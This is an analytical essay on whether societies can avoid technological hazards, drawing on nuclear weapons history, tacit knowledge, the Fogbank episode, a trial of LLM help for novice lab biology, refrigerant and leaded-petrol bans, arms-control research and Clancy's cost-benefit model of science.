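A hazard that needs both A and B is easier to block than one that needs only one of them, because each extra requirement gives people another place to stop it. Extra routes to a hazard make it harder to block, because people have to close all of them. The interdependence of modern technologies therefore isn't enough to show that a society can't suppress a single one. Someone who thinks, as von Neumann did, that they are too intertwined for this also needs to show that the dangerous ones can be reached by several routes, or that every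 step towards them is valuable for other reasons.

The patent evidence suggests that the components of a dangerous invention will usually have other uses, since most inventions consist of things that already existed. But most new patents also combine codes in a new way, so a hazard will often have a last step of its own, which is putting the parts together. That step can be specific to the hazard and still be impossible to block. In the "easy nukes" scenario, forbidding the arrangement of glass, metal and battery would sacrifice nothing useful but achieve very little, since anyone could assemble it and a block has to stop everyone who might try. There would be more to restrict if the last step were as hard as building a good steamboat.

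Bostrom's advice to researchers roughly follows this pattern, although he doesn't present it in these terms. He tells them not to work on biological weapons or laser isotope separation, but only to "think twice" before speeding up enabling technologies such as DNA synthesis machines, which would directly help people develop such things. Biological weapons are close to a last step with no other use, while DNA synthesis machines are more like A or B. Forgoing laser isotope separation would mean losing a benefit, but Bostrom thinks that benefit is only slightly cheaper nuclear energy.

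That last case also shows why people need to say exactly which hazard they are trying to block. Giving up laser isotope separation wouldn't block the atomic bomb, since bombs can also be made with plutonium or with uranium enriched by other methods. But it could block, or help to block, a bomb that somebody can make with little energy and in a small building, and it may require giving up very little.

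These losses are harder to estimate in practice, because people can count only the benefits they know about. Enabling technologies tend to acquire more uses as inventors combine them with other things. If A and B each went on to support ten further benefits of the same size, blocking both would lose 24 benefits out of 25, or 96 per cent, rather than the 80 per cent the society expected when it decided. A and B might also lead to further hazards that nobody had listed. Blocking a last step with no known use is safer, but if somebody later found that it also cured a disease, blocking it would mean losing the cure.

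## Whether an invention can be separated from the people and materials behind it

Avoiding a hazard has so far meant stopping before anyone develops it. Bostrom thinks it can't be avoided afterward, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Even if the survivors of his "easy nukes" scenario forgot how to make the bomb, he says, physicists would rediscover it once they resumed their research.

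This premise combines the claim that people can't make the world forget information once it has spread with the claim that they can't make the world lose an ability. The first claim is usually true, but an ability takes more than information. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a state needs to acquire nuclear weapons, besides the will: fissile material, physicists, chemists, processing plants, specialists in electronics, a great deal of money and institutions that can run a huge construction project. A library could preserve very little of this. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability could close again through "technological regress", but he doubts that anyone could bring this about for a chosen technology.

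### What designers know

The sociologists of science MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) were more hopeful, arguing in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully put into words and perhaps nobody could. Their example is riding a bicycle, which children learn by trying and not from a textbook. Explicit knowledge lasts as long as its copies, but tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, so it can die out if one generation doesn't teach the next. If designing nuclear bombs depends on tacit knowledge, and everyone stops designing them for long enough (they suggest two generations), anyone who wanted bombs again would have to reinvent them.

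Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, physicists there understood the basic idea of the bomb in some detail by early 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner had told a colleague that putting one together would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plans for the laboratory were for about forty people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of around 3,000, partly because it had taken on purifying plutonium, but mainly because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

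MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had computer programs with up to a million lines of code, but they said even the best ones left out important physics. They considered a prediction of a bomb's explosive yield pretty good if it was within 25 per cent. Designers needed judgment to know when to trust a program, and younger ones learned it by working with older ones. One designer tried to write a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". A new recruit needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to finish training. The United States had only fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s.

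Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress tacit knowledge, since a ban is easier to resist if calculation can't replace testing. But the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had some reason to defend their programs. A bigger problem is that most of the interviewees had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Simpler weapons have a larger margin, so judgment might matter much less to a country that would settle for one.

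### Copying a known design

Other countries' programmes help with this problem because their first weapons were simpler. If written knowledge were enough, a country with a full description of a working bomb should have built one much faster than its inventors did. The dates MacKenzie and Spinardi give don't show this.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | What the designers had to begin with |
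|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nuclear physics, but no earlier bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed diagram and description from a spy at Los Alamos |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Former members of the Los Alamos staff |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but apparently no detailed design |

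When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people at his new laboratory, somebody asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that the stolen documents had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The British had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, who compiled a manual from memory. But they had seen only parts of the work, and knowing what a component should be like didn't tell them how to make it. The British had hoped to duplicate the American bomb but eventually had to change the design. According to American officials, Pakistan received a detailed design from China and still took several years to master it.

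These delays are weak evidence of how much skill the design itself required, because each country also had to produce its own fissile material, and they differed in funding and urgency. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a useful comparison because it could use American stocks of fissile material and had access to documents from Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and the first didn't knock down the tower that held the bomb. But Livermore had deliberately tried something different from Los Alamos, so these failures don't show that copying is hard.

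Every country in the table also eventually succeeded, and their first tests all seem to have worked. Most of the countries that later built hydrogen bombs took that second step faster than the United States had. Acquiring tacit knowledge seems to have required time and staff, especially at the beginning, but this didn't stop any of these states.

### The loss of Fogbank

The United States has since lost a small part of its own skill by accident. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and then closed the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, wanted to refurbish the W76 two decades later, it could no longer produce the material. Federal auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that NNSA had lost the knowledge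 because it had kept few records. In answers posted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said it had also lost many experienced staff to retirement.

Remaking Fogbank took several attempts. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* recounts that engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. That September, NNSA made the work a major priority, labelled "Code Blue", but failed again. It found a workable process a year later, after spending another $69 million. The Navy received its first refurbished warhead seven months later, nearly ten years after the refurbishment programme began.

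Better records might not have prevented this, because a skill can evidently include things that even skilled people don't know about. In 2009 Los Alamos published an explanation, which Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* summarizes. The original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The workers hadn't known they needed it, and modern processing had removed it.

Supporters of new warheads used the episode as evidence that expertise was being lost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disagreed with them and thought poor planning and management had mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. GAO's March 2009 report, *Nuclear Weapons*, gives this some support, since it criticizes NNSA for not adequately addressing one of the programme's highest risks. NNSA said that such difficulties were normal when starting to make a complex material,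 and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

On any of these accounts, some twenty years without practice was enough for a very well-funded institution to lose an ability. But it recovered the ability within a few years of trying, so the loss was temporary. A country that had also closed its laboratories and dispersed its scientists would presumably take longer, although we can't infer from Fogbank how much longer.

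### How far uninvention would go

MacKenzie and Spinardi don't claim that the bomb would disappear for good. For one thing, everybody would still know that it can work, which is valuable in itself. The Soviet team could start with plutonium alone because the Americans had already shown that a plutonium bomb worked. The British test of 1952 persuaded people in France that a medium-sized country could afford a weapon. Nielsen has a similar worry about dangerous inventions in general, and compares them to demons in folk stories that people can summon just by saying their names.

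Relevant skills would also survive outside weapons laboratories. People who run nuclear power stations know how to handle fissile materials and predict how neutrons behave in them, and people in mining and other industries know a good deal about explosives. A society would have to give up those industries too to let all these skills lapse.

Finally, there may be an easier way to make a crude bomb. Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer, argued in the 1970s that somebody who had the fissile material could do the rest with things anyone can buy. He and his co-authors were more cautious in a later analysis, where they argued that a terrorist group would need experts in several quite different fields. Nobody is known to have tried, so MacKenzie and Spinardi don't rule out an easier way.

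They therefore compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it would slow down a country that wanted to rearm, perhaps by enough for other countries to notice, particularly if it also had to produce fissile material. They think that uninvention would require a loss of skill, controls on fissile material, and a way of changing what governments want. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) similarly describes irreversible disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions.

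Because skill is lost slowly, people also have a long time to reverse the loss. Suppose that all design work stops when the youngest fully trained designer is 35, that designers retire at 65 and that training takes ten years. If the government changes its mind within 20 years, that designer can still train a successor in the usual way. After 30 years, no working designer is left to teach, though some retired designers might help and written records can still be used.

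Laboratories can also change how they pass on skill. The United States stopped full nuclear tests in the early 1990s. In 2005 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit on one bus. By then the laboratories were trying to train new scientists through simulations and smaller experiments (Gusterson 2005). According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, new facilities and supercomputers have helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation, although senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgment.

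That judgment is hard to assess without a test. The United States also paused testing from 1958 to 1961, and some of the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed remembered people growing more confident in their calculations during the pause. A test afterwards showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons.

### Tools that replace skill

Technology can reduce the need for skill, which may be the best argument against the hope that inventions can be uninvented. At Los Alamos during the war, a group of women spent weeks doing calculations on mechanical calculators, with one adding, another multiplying and so on. By the mid-1990s, anyone could buy a computer as fast as the ones that weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s.

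Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear bomb was a rough test of this. From the mid-1970s it bought equipment and computers from companies in several countries and collected much of the published knowledge. It still had no bomb in 1991, and MacKenzie and Spinardi report that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. But Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and foreign governments had intercepted some of its purchases, so a lack of skill wasn't the only obstacle.

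An American experiment from the 1960s provides some evidence for the opposite view. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one from public information. They produced a design on paper. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous experienced designers worked out what would have happened. The experiment shows that newcomers can learn the explicit part of the subject, but the physicists relied on experts for their test results and did not attempt the fabrication that gave the British and Soviet teams so much trouble.

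Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), finds that state and terrorist bioweapons programmes usually achieved less than their sponsors expected, even though biological weapons seem to need much less industry than nuclear ones. She thinks the greatest barrier is specialized knowledge, and that a programme's success depends on whether its organisation lets people create and share it. This is particularly difficult in a secret programme, because keeping people apart helps to avoid detection but also stops them from learning from one another.

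Artificial intelligence might supply some of what such groups lack, since a chatbot can answer questions that a textbook doesn't anticipate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no laboratory instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use large language models, the AI behind chatbots, without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was how many participants completed three tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence.

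Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times as high. The researchers therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. People with AI did tend to get further through the procedures, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

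Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which makes sense if much of the difficulty was in knowing what to do with one's hands. Video somewhat complicates the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, because it can show a stranger a technique that nobody has managed to describe. The models gave good step-by-step instructions but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

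These were the leading models of mid-2025, and newer ones may well make fewer of those mistakes. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026, so nobody has shown whether better answers make up for a lack of practice.

Five people also succeeded without AI, which is easy to overlook when comparing the groups. About one novice in fifteen learned to do all three tasks in eight weeks, with no teacher. This shows that a skill can be difficult for most people and still not be much of a barrier if many try. It doesn't mean that one person in fifteen could cause a pandemic, because the novices had a proper laboratory and weren't making a weapon.

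### Recipes and crafts

An invention is like a recipe if a stranger could reproduce it with complete written instructions and ordinary materials. It is more like a craft if the stranger would also need practice, teachers, special materials or a large organisation.

| Hazard | What the instructions leave out | Behaves like |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing bleach with ammonia | Nothing | A recipe |
| "Easy nukes" | Nothing, because Bostrom stipulates this | A recipe |
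| A crude nuclear bomb, for someone who already has the fissile material | Probably skill in several fields, though experts have disagreed | Unclear |
| A national nuclear arsenal | Skill, materials and a large organisation | A craft |
| Making Fogbank | Practice, and an impurity nobody had noticed | A craft |
| Constructing a virus in a laboratory | Hands-on skill, which a few novices acquired in weeks | A craft, but a fairly easy one |

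Nielsen gives a purer example of a recipe. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would have no reason to suspect it was possible. Once they understood enough chemistry, anyone who could make a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the sand and consumed everything in its path. The inhabitants could hardly uninvent this, since only their ignorance had protected them.

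Bostrom's premise is therefore right about recipes but too strong for crafts. The exception for crafts helps little in a scenario like "easy nukes", because a hazard that almost anyone can use has to be a recipe or an easy craft. Letting skills lapse could do more to reduce a danger like the "safe first strike", which requires two states with large arsenals and the people to maintain them.

Nuclear weapons were a grey ball in 1945, but they could become a black ball much later if people invent tools that remove the need for both scarce materials and rare skills.

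## Whether useful and harmful uses can be separated

People who let a skill lapse, or keep a material scarce, give up the good it did as well as the harm. They would lose less if they could stop only the harmful uses. In *Fortune* magazine in June 1955, von Neumann, a mathematician and member of the US Atomic Energy Commission who had advised Los Alamos, argued that nobody could separate the uses this way for long. He expected new technology over the next few decades, including very cheap energy, more automation and deliberate control of the climate. He thought all of it was useful but could also be destructive. For example, the knowledge needed to improve the climate would also be useful in climatic warfare.

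### Von Neumann's argument

One obvious remedy is to ban the worst technologies and keep the rest. Von Neumann called this a "pseudosolution", for roughly these reasons:

1. The parts of technology, and the sciences behind them, are so intertwined that in the long run people could suppress one part only by ending all technological progress.
2. Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. His evidence is military secrecy, which keeps a subject apart from open science for perhaps half a decade.
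3. If people divided a field into useful and harmful subjects, the division would probably dissolve within a decade.
4. A ban would have to last and to apply worldwide, because any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. An authority capable of enforcing it could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts.
5. Banning invention is contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age. People would accept it only if the disasters they feared had already happened. He considered this the most important reason.

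The claim about intertwining is by far the strongest, and he gives little support for it. By the earlier measure of entanglement, it means that blocking a harmful technology would sacrifice nearly 100 per cent of the benefits of future progress, even if done in the least damaging way. Useful and harmful techniques could be closely related without this being true. A poisonous mushroom may look just like an edible one, but a cook who can't tell them apart only has to give up mushrooms. His phrase "in the long run" also leaves open how long a narrower ban might last.

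His estimate for secrecy has held up fairly well for ideas. The early Soviet bomb and Livermore's experiment with three novice designers both fit it. But a rule against a harmful use can work without keeping anything secret. Most people know roughly how to forge a signature, and laws against forgery still do some good. Controls on fissile material help too, even though the idea of the bomb has long been public. The fact that secrets don't last long is therefore weak evidence that other restrictions would fail as quickly.

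### Safe and dangerous atomic energy

Nine years before von Neumann's article, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) tried to divide his own field, atomic energy, into useful and harmful parts. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* advised the US government on how the world might control atomic energy. It divided the field by activity, whereas von Neumann wrote about dividing subjects.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* defines an activity as dangerous if it solves one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or would do so after subtle alterations. The problems are getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning it into weapons. Uranium mining therefore counts as dangerous, even though making a bomb takes much more work. The report proposes giving an international agency a monopoly on all these activities, on the grounds that inspectors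 alone couldn't police them as long as rival nations were carrying them out.

The consultants would have left countries and companies free to carry out safe activities, meaning those that, with minimal supervision, were physically incapable of contributing to a bomb whatever their operators wanted. The clearest case was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and research, followed by small research reactors. Power reactors running on "denatured" fuel were a more marginal case. Denatured fuel is fissile material in a form that still works in a reactor but that no known method could turn into an effective bomb. Reversing the denaturing was possible but would take a complex plant and considerable skill. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

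The safe power reactors could have different owners and locations from the dangerous ones, but they depended on the dangerous ones for fuel. Each kilowatt of safe power required about one kilowatt of dangerous power, so the agency would have to run about half the industry.

The agency was never tested, because the Soviet Union vetoed a version of the plan at the United Nations. The technical distinction has held up better for uranium than for plutonium. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, is in effect denatured, because a country still needs an enrichment plant to turn it into bomb material. But American officials later disclosed that a successful nuclear test in 1962 had used what they called reactor-grade plutonium.

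The consultants had warned that new developments could make denatured material usable, and that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". They wanted the agency to have enough expertise to keep redrawing it. Their view partly agrees with von Neumann's, since a division that nobody maintains would probably dissolve. But he doesn't consider a division that people regularly revise, which could last much longer.

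### Petrol and refrigerants

Leaded petrol is a counterexample to the claim that people can suppress one technology only by ending all progress. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a fault in which some of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. It also put lead into the air, which damages children's brains. Refiners could prevent knocking without lead by changing the mixture of hydrocarbons in petrol or adding other compounds such as ethanol. Countries stopped selling leaded petrol for cars one by one, ending with Algeria in 2021, without giving up cars, oil refining or chemistry.

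The phase-out of leaded gasoline wasn't a complete success. It took a century, and many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. One substitute, the additive MTBE, leaked from storage tanks and contaminated groundwater in the United States, and many states then banned it. But people lost far less by giving up leaded gasoline than they would if technological progress ended.

Refrigerants show how a substitute can bring a new problem. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which can poison people if they leak. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists developed as refrigerants around 1930, don't burn and have very low toxicity, so they seemed much safer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.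 Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs, and later to phase them out.

Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do hardly any damage to the ozone layer. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of the HFC that became standard in car air conditioners warms the climate over a thousand times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, though far less than the CFC it replaced. As air conditioning spread, HFCs would have caused a lot of warming, so governments needed another agreement, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, to reduce their use. Some of the alternatives to HFCs, including ammonia, are flammable.

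In these cases, people separated the use from the harm by finding another way to do the same job, which they could do only for harms they knew about. In 1930 nobody could have tested a refrigerant for damage to the ozone layer, because nobody knew that refrigerants could cause any. Any judgment that a technology's benefits can be separated from its harms is therefore provisional.

The Montreal Protocol also counts against von Neumann's view that a worldwide ban would need an almost perfect world authority. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined it without first settling their conflicts. Some producers cheated. Emissions of one CFC rose after 2012, when production should already have stopped, and scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China by measuring the air. Emissions later fell again. People also accepted the restrictions before the worst had happened, although scientists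 had by then found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

However, both cases are easier than the ones that worried von Neumann. Nobody wanted lead in the air or chlorine in the stratosphere, so a good substitute satisfied nearly everyone. People who want a weapon want the harm, so no harmless substitute will satisfy them. A little cheating on a CFC ban also does little damage, while a few hidden bombs could matter a great deal. And governments were restricting existing products, not trying to prevent their invention. These bans are good evidence that people can give up a harmful product cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent a harmful invention or stop somebody from misusing a useful one.

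### Ellul's stronger claim

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that the good and bad effects of "technique" were inseparable in principle, even if nobody wanted the bad ones. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, explains that technique includes rationally ordered methods as well as machines. Political propaganda and assembly-line production are both techniques in this sense. Von Neumann thought technology was neutral, in that people could apply it to any purpose, and he would have preferred eliminating war to banning technologies. Ellul's claim is stronger because, on his view, even good intentions or world peace would not free technique of its bad effects.

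One of Ellul's reasons was that techniques form a single system. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, he thought it mattered little whether people learned to use a technique rightly, because each one makes sense only as part of the whole. Another reason was that people don't really choose between techniques. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul says that once people have measured which method is most efficient, they adopt it as automatically as they accept that 4 is greater than 3. A group that prefers another method will lose to a group that uses the most efficient one. He also thought individual inventors had become much less important, since by 1939 atomic research had reached almost the same point in five countries. In a later book, *The Technological Bluff*, he wrote that events had entirely confirmed what he said thirty years before and that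 he had nothing to correct.

Leaded petrol looks like a problem for Ellul, because governments gave it up to protect people's health even though it was a cheap and effective way to prevent knocking. He says that people abandon an excellent method only when they find it less efficient from another point of view. Lead might then count as an inefficient way to run a country that wants healthy children. But any reason for rejecting a technology could count as a kind of efficiency in this sense, so no evidence could refute him. This answer also greatly weakens his claim that good and bad effects are inseparable. If people automatically drop technologies that are bad for their health, they can separate at least some of the good from the bad.

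In an essay that The New Atlantis describes, Ellul argued that technique as a whole had escaped human control, even if people could govern particular technologies. He could be right, but we would still learn little about whether a society can avoid one particular hazard.

He is more convincing on the weaker claim that every technique has both good and bad ends. Acton Institute's *Technological Bluff*, a review of the later book, concedes that he may be right about this. Every refrigerant mentioned above has some drawback, but the drawbacks differ greatly in size, and accepting a somewhat flammable gas to avoid damaging the ozone layer is a good exchange.

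### Telling military and civilian uses apart

The examples of petrol and refrigerants help least with understanding deliberate military use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, as von Neumann thought. States have nevertheless agreed to limit many weapons. Vaynman and Volpe explain why states can agree on limits for some weapons but not others by distinguishing two properties that the term "dual-use" conflates.

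The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because of its heavy guns and armour, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

The second factor is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on the technology's price. Nuclear technology has enormous effects but few uses, while drones have many uses.

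States that agree to limit a technology will want to check that others are keeping the agreement. If its military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating. If the technology is widespread, close inspection may reveal other military and commercial secrets. States can often cope with one of these problems, but when they face both, any inspection strict enough to be useful is likely to reveal too much for them to accept.

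Vaynman and Volpe looked at 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, so they count as 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | 2 cases, long-range rockets since 1970 and space technology before 1970. States reached agreements on both. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. States reached many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
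| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements by keeping them narrow, adding inspections or both. | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and space technology since 1970. States reached almost no agreements. |

Several technologies moved from one group to another, so the same technology can be compared at different times. Vaynman and Volpe describe two of these, rockets and space technology, in detail. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile programme. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still used open launch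 pads. American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better spy satellites helped too, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had become easier to distinguish.

The useful and harmful uses of space technology became harder to separate over time. Early satellites did only a few things, and American officials were confident that they could recognize one that carried a strategic weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans such weapons from orbit, therefore has no provisions for checking compliance with the ban. But during the 1970s, crewed spaceflight turned towards space stations and similar craft that could carry out many kinds of rendezvous in orbit. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space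 Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans had similar suspicions about Soviet spacecraft. By then satellites also had many military and commercial uses, so inspections would have revealed too much. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Von Neumann expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to disappear in about a decade. He was roughly right about space technology, where the division was clear from 1957 until about 1970. But for rockets the division became clearer over time and was still clear in 2020, the end of the period Vaynman and Volpe studied. Whether a division lasts seems to depend on how the engineering develops, and there is no general tendency for it to disappear.

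Nuclear technology shows how states can cope when military and civilian uses look alike. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons can run such plants if they accept international inspections. Barnard and colleagues had thought nations should not run them. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted the inspections because nuclear plants are isolated, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no wider military risk.

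There are reasons for caution about these findings. Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves and scored each property only as high or low. In several cases, such as torpedoes and hypersonic vehicles, they couldn't separate the effect of technology from other influences. States also agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, although biotechnology is in the group where they expect agreements to fail. Vaynman and Volpe count the ban as support for their argument because it has serious verification problems, but a sceptic could call it an exception.

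The study also excludes components and enabling technologies, such as microprocessors and electricity, on the grounds that states have little to gain from limiting them. That is reasonable in a study of arms control. But von Neumann's claim about intertwining is most plausible for those technologies, so the study mainly tests his other claims.

Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to be among the technologies for which agreements fail, because military and civilian systems will probably look alike and both will be widespread. They suggest that states may do better to restrict how others use AI instead of whether they have it. The disadvantage is that nobody can respond to a violation until the damage has happened.

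### Weighing science as a whole

If people couldn't separate useful from harmful research, they would have to decide whether science as a whole does more good than harm. Clancy (2024) tries to calculate this in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, wants to evaluate grants that make scientific institutions more effective, such as grants for trials of how agencies award money. He treats science as a whole because these grants would speed up dangerous research along with everything else, so he doesn't need to assume that science is indivisible. He quotes von Neumann's argument but points out that even a delay of several years, which von Neumann seems to think possible, might be quite valuable.

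Clancy considers the danger that small groups will become able to engineer deadly viruses. He calls the period after this happens the "time of perils" and assumes that it raises everyone's annual chance of dying by some amount d. Pausing all science for a year would delay this period by a year, but people would also lose a year of scientific progress.

He introduces the model with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. Let U be the value of a whole life. If science continues, the child spends one more year in danger, which costs dU on average. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the total cost is 2dU. The benefits arrive late, so only the grandchild gets them. They raise the value of the grandchild's life by a fraction x through higher income and a fraction y through better health, which makes them worth about (x + y)U. Science is worth continuing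 if

2dU < (x + y)U, or d < (x + y)/2.

Clancy then estimates x and y from past trends.

- For income, he assumes that a year of science makes people 0.25 per cent richer from then on. He measures the value of income on a logarithmic scale and gives a year of healthy life a value of 2 on that scale, so x is 0.0025/2, or 0.125 per cent.
- For health, he starts from a global life expectancy of 72.8 years that was rising by 0.338 years annually. He attributes 56 per cent of the rise to science, which makes y about 0.261 per cent.

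The break-even risk is therefore 0.193 per cent a year, or roughly 1 in 500. Clancy thinks the true figure probably lies between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent.

The full model replaces the family with the whole population. It compares a future in which science continues with one in which it stops for a year. If n(t) is the number of people alive in year t and u(t) is how well off each of them is, and n′(t) and u′(t) are the same quantities after a pause, then

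value of a year of science = the sum over all years of pᵗ × [n(t)u(t) − n′(t)u′(t)].

Here p is the chance each year that the world stays similar enough to the past for historical trends to be a useful guide. Clancy gives distant years less weight because he is less sure what science will do for people then, not because he thinks future people matter less. At this stage he assumes that pausing science doesn't affect the chance that the world will change beyond recognition, for example because civilization collapses.

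The more detailed versions give a break-even risk of about 0.12 to 0.15 per cent a year. Clancy compares this with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated catastrophic risks. About half were "superforecasters", who have a good record on short-term questions, and the rest were experts in the relevant subjects. He thinks their forecasts imply that d is between 0.002 and 0.04 per cent. Even the highest of these is only a third of the lower break-even figure, so on these forecasts the benefits of science far outweigh the added risk. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

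The conclusion depends on how long the benefits last. If they help every later generation, counting more generations strengthens the case for science. With four generations in the simple calculation, starting from the child, the break-even risk rises to 0.29 per cent. But if only the grandchild benefits and all four generations share the risk, the break-even risk falls to about 0.1 per cent. On the tournament's forecasts, the benefits of science would still outweigh its risks, but by a smaller margin.

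Extinction risk could reverse the result. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times that of the superforecasters. In one version of the model, it is better not to speed up science if the experts are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of current human welfare. Reaching the same conclusion from the superforecasters' estimates requires valuing the distant future extremely highly. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Only 14 of the participants were experts in biosecurity, so their forecasts are weak evidence for a decision either way. The tournament also took place in 2022, and Clancy expects advances in artificial intelligence to make biological weapons easier to develop.

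Pausing the most dangerous research could be right even if pausing all of science would be a mistake. Suppose that 5 per cent of research creates all the danger and provides 5 per cent of the benefits. Pausing only that research would sacrifice a twentieth of the benefits lost by pausing all of science, so the break-even risk in the simple calculation would fall from about 0.2 to about 0.01 per cent a year. This is within the range that Clancy draws from the forecasts. But this approach requires that people can identify the dangerous 5 per cent in advance, and that the other 95 per cent can proceed without it.

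## Whether the risks of several technologies can be assessed singly and added

Dividing research into a dangerous 5 per cent and a safe 95 per cent assumes that the danger comes from individual pieces of research. It could also come from combinations, as it does with bleach and ammonia.

To define this more precisely, start with a world that has neither technology A nor technology B. Let R(A) be the annual risk of catastrophe that A would add to this world by itself, R(B) the risk that B would add by itself, and R(A, B) the risk that both would add together. The risks are additive if

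R(A, B) = R(A) + R(B).

The interaction is whatever is left over when they aren't:

interaction = R(A, B) − R(A) − R(B).

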